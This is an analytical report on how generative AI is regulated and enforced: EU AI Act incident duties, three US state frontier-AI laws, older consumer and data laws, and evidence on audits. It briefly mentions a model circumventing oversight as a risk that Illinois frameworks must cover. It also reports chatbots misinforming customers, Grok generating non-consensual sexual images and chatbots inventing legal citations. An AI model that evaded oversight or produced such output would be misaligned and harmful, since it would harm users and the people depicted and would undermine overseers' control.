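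Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

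*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the reporting threshold as vague, because a company must first decide whether the harm is "serious". The company also has an incentive to decide that it isn't. A fixed list of examples would help, though it couldn't cover every case.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the amendment's preamble, this had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The delay may be longer for some systems, because a system placed on the market before the new dates is exempt from most of the duties until its design changes significantly. A provider could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell the same version for years. Generative systems change often, so many would lose this exemption fairly soon, but the exemption gives providers a reason to describe an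 update as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Three state laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a template.

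| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; file a disclosure statement | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |
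| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Enforcer | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | State Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

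The Illinois dates come from Latham & Watkins, a law firm. The penalties come from Carahsoft, a software distributor, which also says that private individuals cannot sue under the law.

Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for failing to follow its own published framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Breaking such a promise carried no legal penalty in 2023, but it can cost a company money in 2026. However, the developer still writes the framework and can change it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would probably have allowed Anthropic to replace its pledge to pause.

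State penalties are small for large developers. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU's 3% limit would allow a $600 million fine on that developer. The state penalty alone gives a large developer little reason to delay a profitable release, though a state could fine it for several violations at once, and bad publicity may matter more than the money.

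California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. They also dropped a duty to publish risk assessments of models that developers use only internally, and developers now send the state confidential summaries instead. CalMatters notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may encourage fuller reports, but it also means outsiders have to rely on the state's anonymised yearly summary.

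Illinois is the first of the three states to require developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, requires the framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight. An auditor with access could check both, which outsiders could hardly do from public documents.

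### What these laws leave uncovered

Most companies that develop or use generative AI fall outside the state laws. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could release a dangerous model without having to publish a safety framework. The revenue thresholds spare small companies the cost of complying, and until recently only large companies could afford to train the most powerful models. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, especially an open-weight model that thousands of other companies can download.

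The AI Act covers small developers but exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. It also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who uses a chatbot to help sue a landlord therefore has no duties under the Act, although people without lawyers account for most of the invented citations in US courts.

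The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not cover most ordinary office use. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not summarising claims. An insurer would have to monitor a model that sets health premiums, but the high-risk rules would not require it to check the summaries its claims tool produces. The Act does require every deployer to support its staff's AI literacy. An amendment softened this duty, which now "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" of literacy.

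The Act also doesn't make clear how it treats shadow AI. It defines a deployer as a person or organization that uses a system "under its authority", and an employer could argue that a chatbot on a claims handler's private phone was never under its authority. The opposite reading is also reasonable, since the handler is doing the employer's work. Until a court decides, an employer that looks for shadow AI may take on duties it could otherwise have denied.

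Many harms are individually too small to report. The insurer's assistant could give 400 customers a wrong answer in a month and cost them £100 each, a total of £40,000, without any single error looking like serious harm to property. If the errors fell mainly on Polish speakers, they could amount to unlawful discrimination, which counts as a serious incident even if each loss is small. But the duty to report applies only to high-risk systems and, according to Latham & Watkins, to the most powerful general-purpose models under a separate article.

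The state thresholds are higher still. California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The suicide at issue in *Raine v. OpenAI* would probably not be reportable under this law. A separate California law, SB 243, partly fills this gap. Since January 2026, it has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

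### How older law reaches generative AI

Older laws have no special threshold for AI, so they are useful against everyday harms. But they usually work only after someone notices the harm, and several of the best-known penalties did not last or came from settlements.

Data protection law applies whenever a system handles information about identifiable people. In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly because it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open about it. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The case therefore only weakly supports the common claim that regulators have made AI companies pay for privacy breaches.

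Consumer protection law forbids companies from misleading customers about what a product can do. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. In a settlement that became final in February 2025, the company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that its product performs like a human lawyer. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the accusation.

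Another FTC case shows that this kind of enforcement depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC ordered Rytr to stop offering a tool that wrote detailed customer reviews from very little information. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order because it considered the complaint legally inadequate and the order a burden on AI innovation.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* lost $5,000, but professional discipline can take away a lawyer's living for a time. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He discovered the problem before the hearing and said nothing, then blamed an intern when the judge questioned the citations. A disciplinary judge approved an agreed suspension of a year and a day, of which Crabill had to serve 90 days. The suspension was partly for lying about the error.

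A company can also be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

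The amount is tiny, and a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may not have been generative. But the tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that reasoning does not depend on the technology. A customer whom the insurer's assistant had wrongly told she was covered for flooding could make the same argument, and the insurer could not defend itself by showing that nobody had read the conversation.

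Lawsuits over deaths are harder to predict. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a companion chatbot for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was liable.

### The enforcement record

Regulators could not have issued fines under some of the new duties by early December 2026, because those duties had not yet begun. The European Commission had been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) came out less than two weeks before the transparency duties began to apply. An absence of fines under these rules would therefore be poor evidence of whether companies comply or whether regulators are weak.

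California has had the longest to act. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. This was a campaign group's accusation, not a finding by the Attorney General. The dispute does reveal a weakness in the law, because vague wording helps protect a company that can be penalised for breaking its own framework.

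The sexualised images that Grok produced from late December 2025 led to much faster action, nearly all of it under older laws.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Step | Status of that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok | Temporary; both restored access within about three weeks |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Began an investigation of X | Opened case |
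| 14–16 January | California's Attorney General | Began an investigation, then demanded that xAI stop | Opened case and a demand, not a court order |
| 26 January | European Commission | Began proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms | Opened case |
| 3 February | The UK's data protection regulator | Began investigations of X and xAI | Opened case |
| 17 February | Ireland's data protection regulator | Began an inquiry into X | Opened case |
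| 26 March | A court in Amsterdam | Ordered a stop to such images in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 a day | Interim court decision |

Headline writers often group all seven steps together as "action against Grok". Five of them only opened investigations, which shows only that an authority had reason to look. The blocks and the Dutch order had immediate effects, but none of the seven was a fine.

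Full investigations are slow. The Commission opened an earlier case against X under the same law in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025 over issues unrelated to Grok, such as misleading account verification. If the Grok case took as long, a decision would come in early 2028.

The EU's new ban is partly a response to this kind of abuse. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not offer a system whose purpose is to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or any child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general system if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse. Deployers break the law only if they use a system to create such material.

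The second test amounts to a limited duty to monitor. A company that received thousands of complaints about such images and left the feature unchanged for a week would struggle to argue that it had corrected reported misuse. The preamble gives abuse detection and a complaints procedure as examples of safeguards, and it allows for publishers of open-weight models having less control. The ban cannot apply to images that Grok made in January, but if it happened again, the AI Office could fine the provider up to 7% of its turnover.

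### Does enforcement change conduct?

In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, business leaders named the rules that influenced their decisions on responsible AI:

| Rule | 2024 | 2025 | Can an authority fine a company for breaking it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | 65% | 60% | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% | Yes, but few duties applied in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not asked | 36% | No |
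| NIST framework | Not asked | 33% | No |
| US executive order on AI | 19% | 21% | No |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% | No |
| None | 17% | 12% | – |

The GDPR, the most influential rule in the survey, carries large fines and has been enforced for years, which fits the view that enforcement matters. But it also applies to far more companies than the other rules, and more than a third of respondents cited a voluntary standard. The share that cited an executive order even rose in the year President Trump revoked his predecessor's order. The survey is weak evidence about conduct, because "influence" could mean anything from redesigning a product to mentioning a rule in a presentation.

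Companies may also prepare for a law before it applies. Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to encourage companies to build the necessary skills. This could explain why 43% cited the AI Act before its main duties applied. The postponement weakens this incentive, because a manager who asked for a monitoring budget in 2025 by pointing to the August 2026 deadline can no longer use that argument.

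Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. An outsider cannot tell whether the 373 employers with no audit found were exempt or in breach, because many may not have used such tools, and the law lets employers decide for themselves whether their tool plays a large enough part in hiring to count.

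The city barely enforced the law. A 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Complaints are a poor way to enforce the law because rejected applicants rarely know that software was used in the decision.

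The design of an audit also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to undergo pollution audits. Normally each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced pollution.

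This is the best evidence here that enforcement can change conduct, because the plants were assigned at random and the researchers measured pollution directly. Smokestack pollution is easier to measure than the safety of a language model, so the effect on AI developers could be smaller. The study still gives Illinois reason for concern, because developers there will hire their own auditors. The state could adopt the Gujarat remedy by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them through a fee on developers. One advantage of the Illinois law over New York City's is that it's clear who must comply, because the law covers a handful of well-known companies.

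A change in conduct can also fade. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Within a week, the sites were sharing data with 15% fewer outside technology companies, but by the end of the year the number had returned to its old level. The first very large fine, €50 million for Google, came only in January 2019. Websites may have relaxed when no penalties arrived, though other explanations are possible, such as websites adding new services that complied with the law.

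Regulators have also changed how AI companies behave. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The temporary order led to more visible changes than the later fine did. The regulators' effect on Grok is less clear, because X was also under public pressure when it restricted image editing.

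### Paperwork and burden

Critics say these laws produce documents rather than safer systems and hurt small companies most. There is evidence for both complaints. The GDPR study found that the market for website technology became 17% more concentrated in the first week, because sites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers. In the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey, 41% of respondents cited regulatory uncertainty as a main obstacle to responsible AI measures. A company that pays lawyers to work out which rules apply has less money left for testing.

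The EU accepted much of this argument in its amendment. Small companies may use simplified documentation, and the Commission can no longer impose a single monitoring plan template on every provider of a high-risk system. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

However, the burden is easy to exaggerate. Most office uses of generative AI carry few duties under the Act, and the state laws apply only to companies that can easily afford them. In the same survey, 19% of respondents said responsible AI policies had brought their products to market faster, and 16% said the policies had slowed them down. These were the companies' own policies, not legal duties, but the answers do not suggest that checks always cause delay.

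The complaint about paperwork is stronger, and it is mainly about what the law should require. Deng and colleagues want regulators to favour "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". A duty to have a monitoring policy is easy to satisfy and gives a regulator little information. A duty to report the measured error rate, the sample behind it and the last action someone took because of it would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. For the insurer, grading 400 answers a month at five minutes each would take about 33 hours of staff time, and the regulator could regrade 40 of them to check the results.
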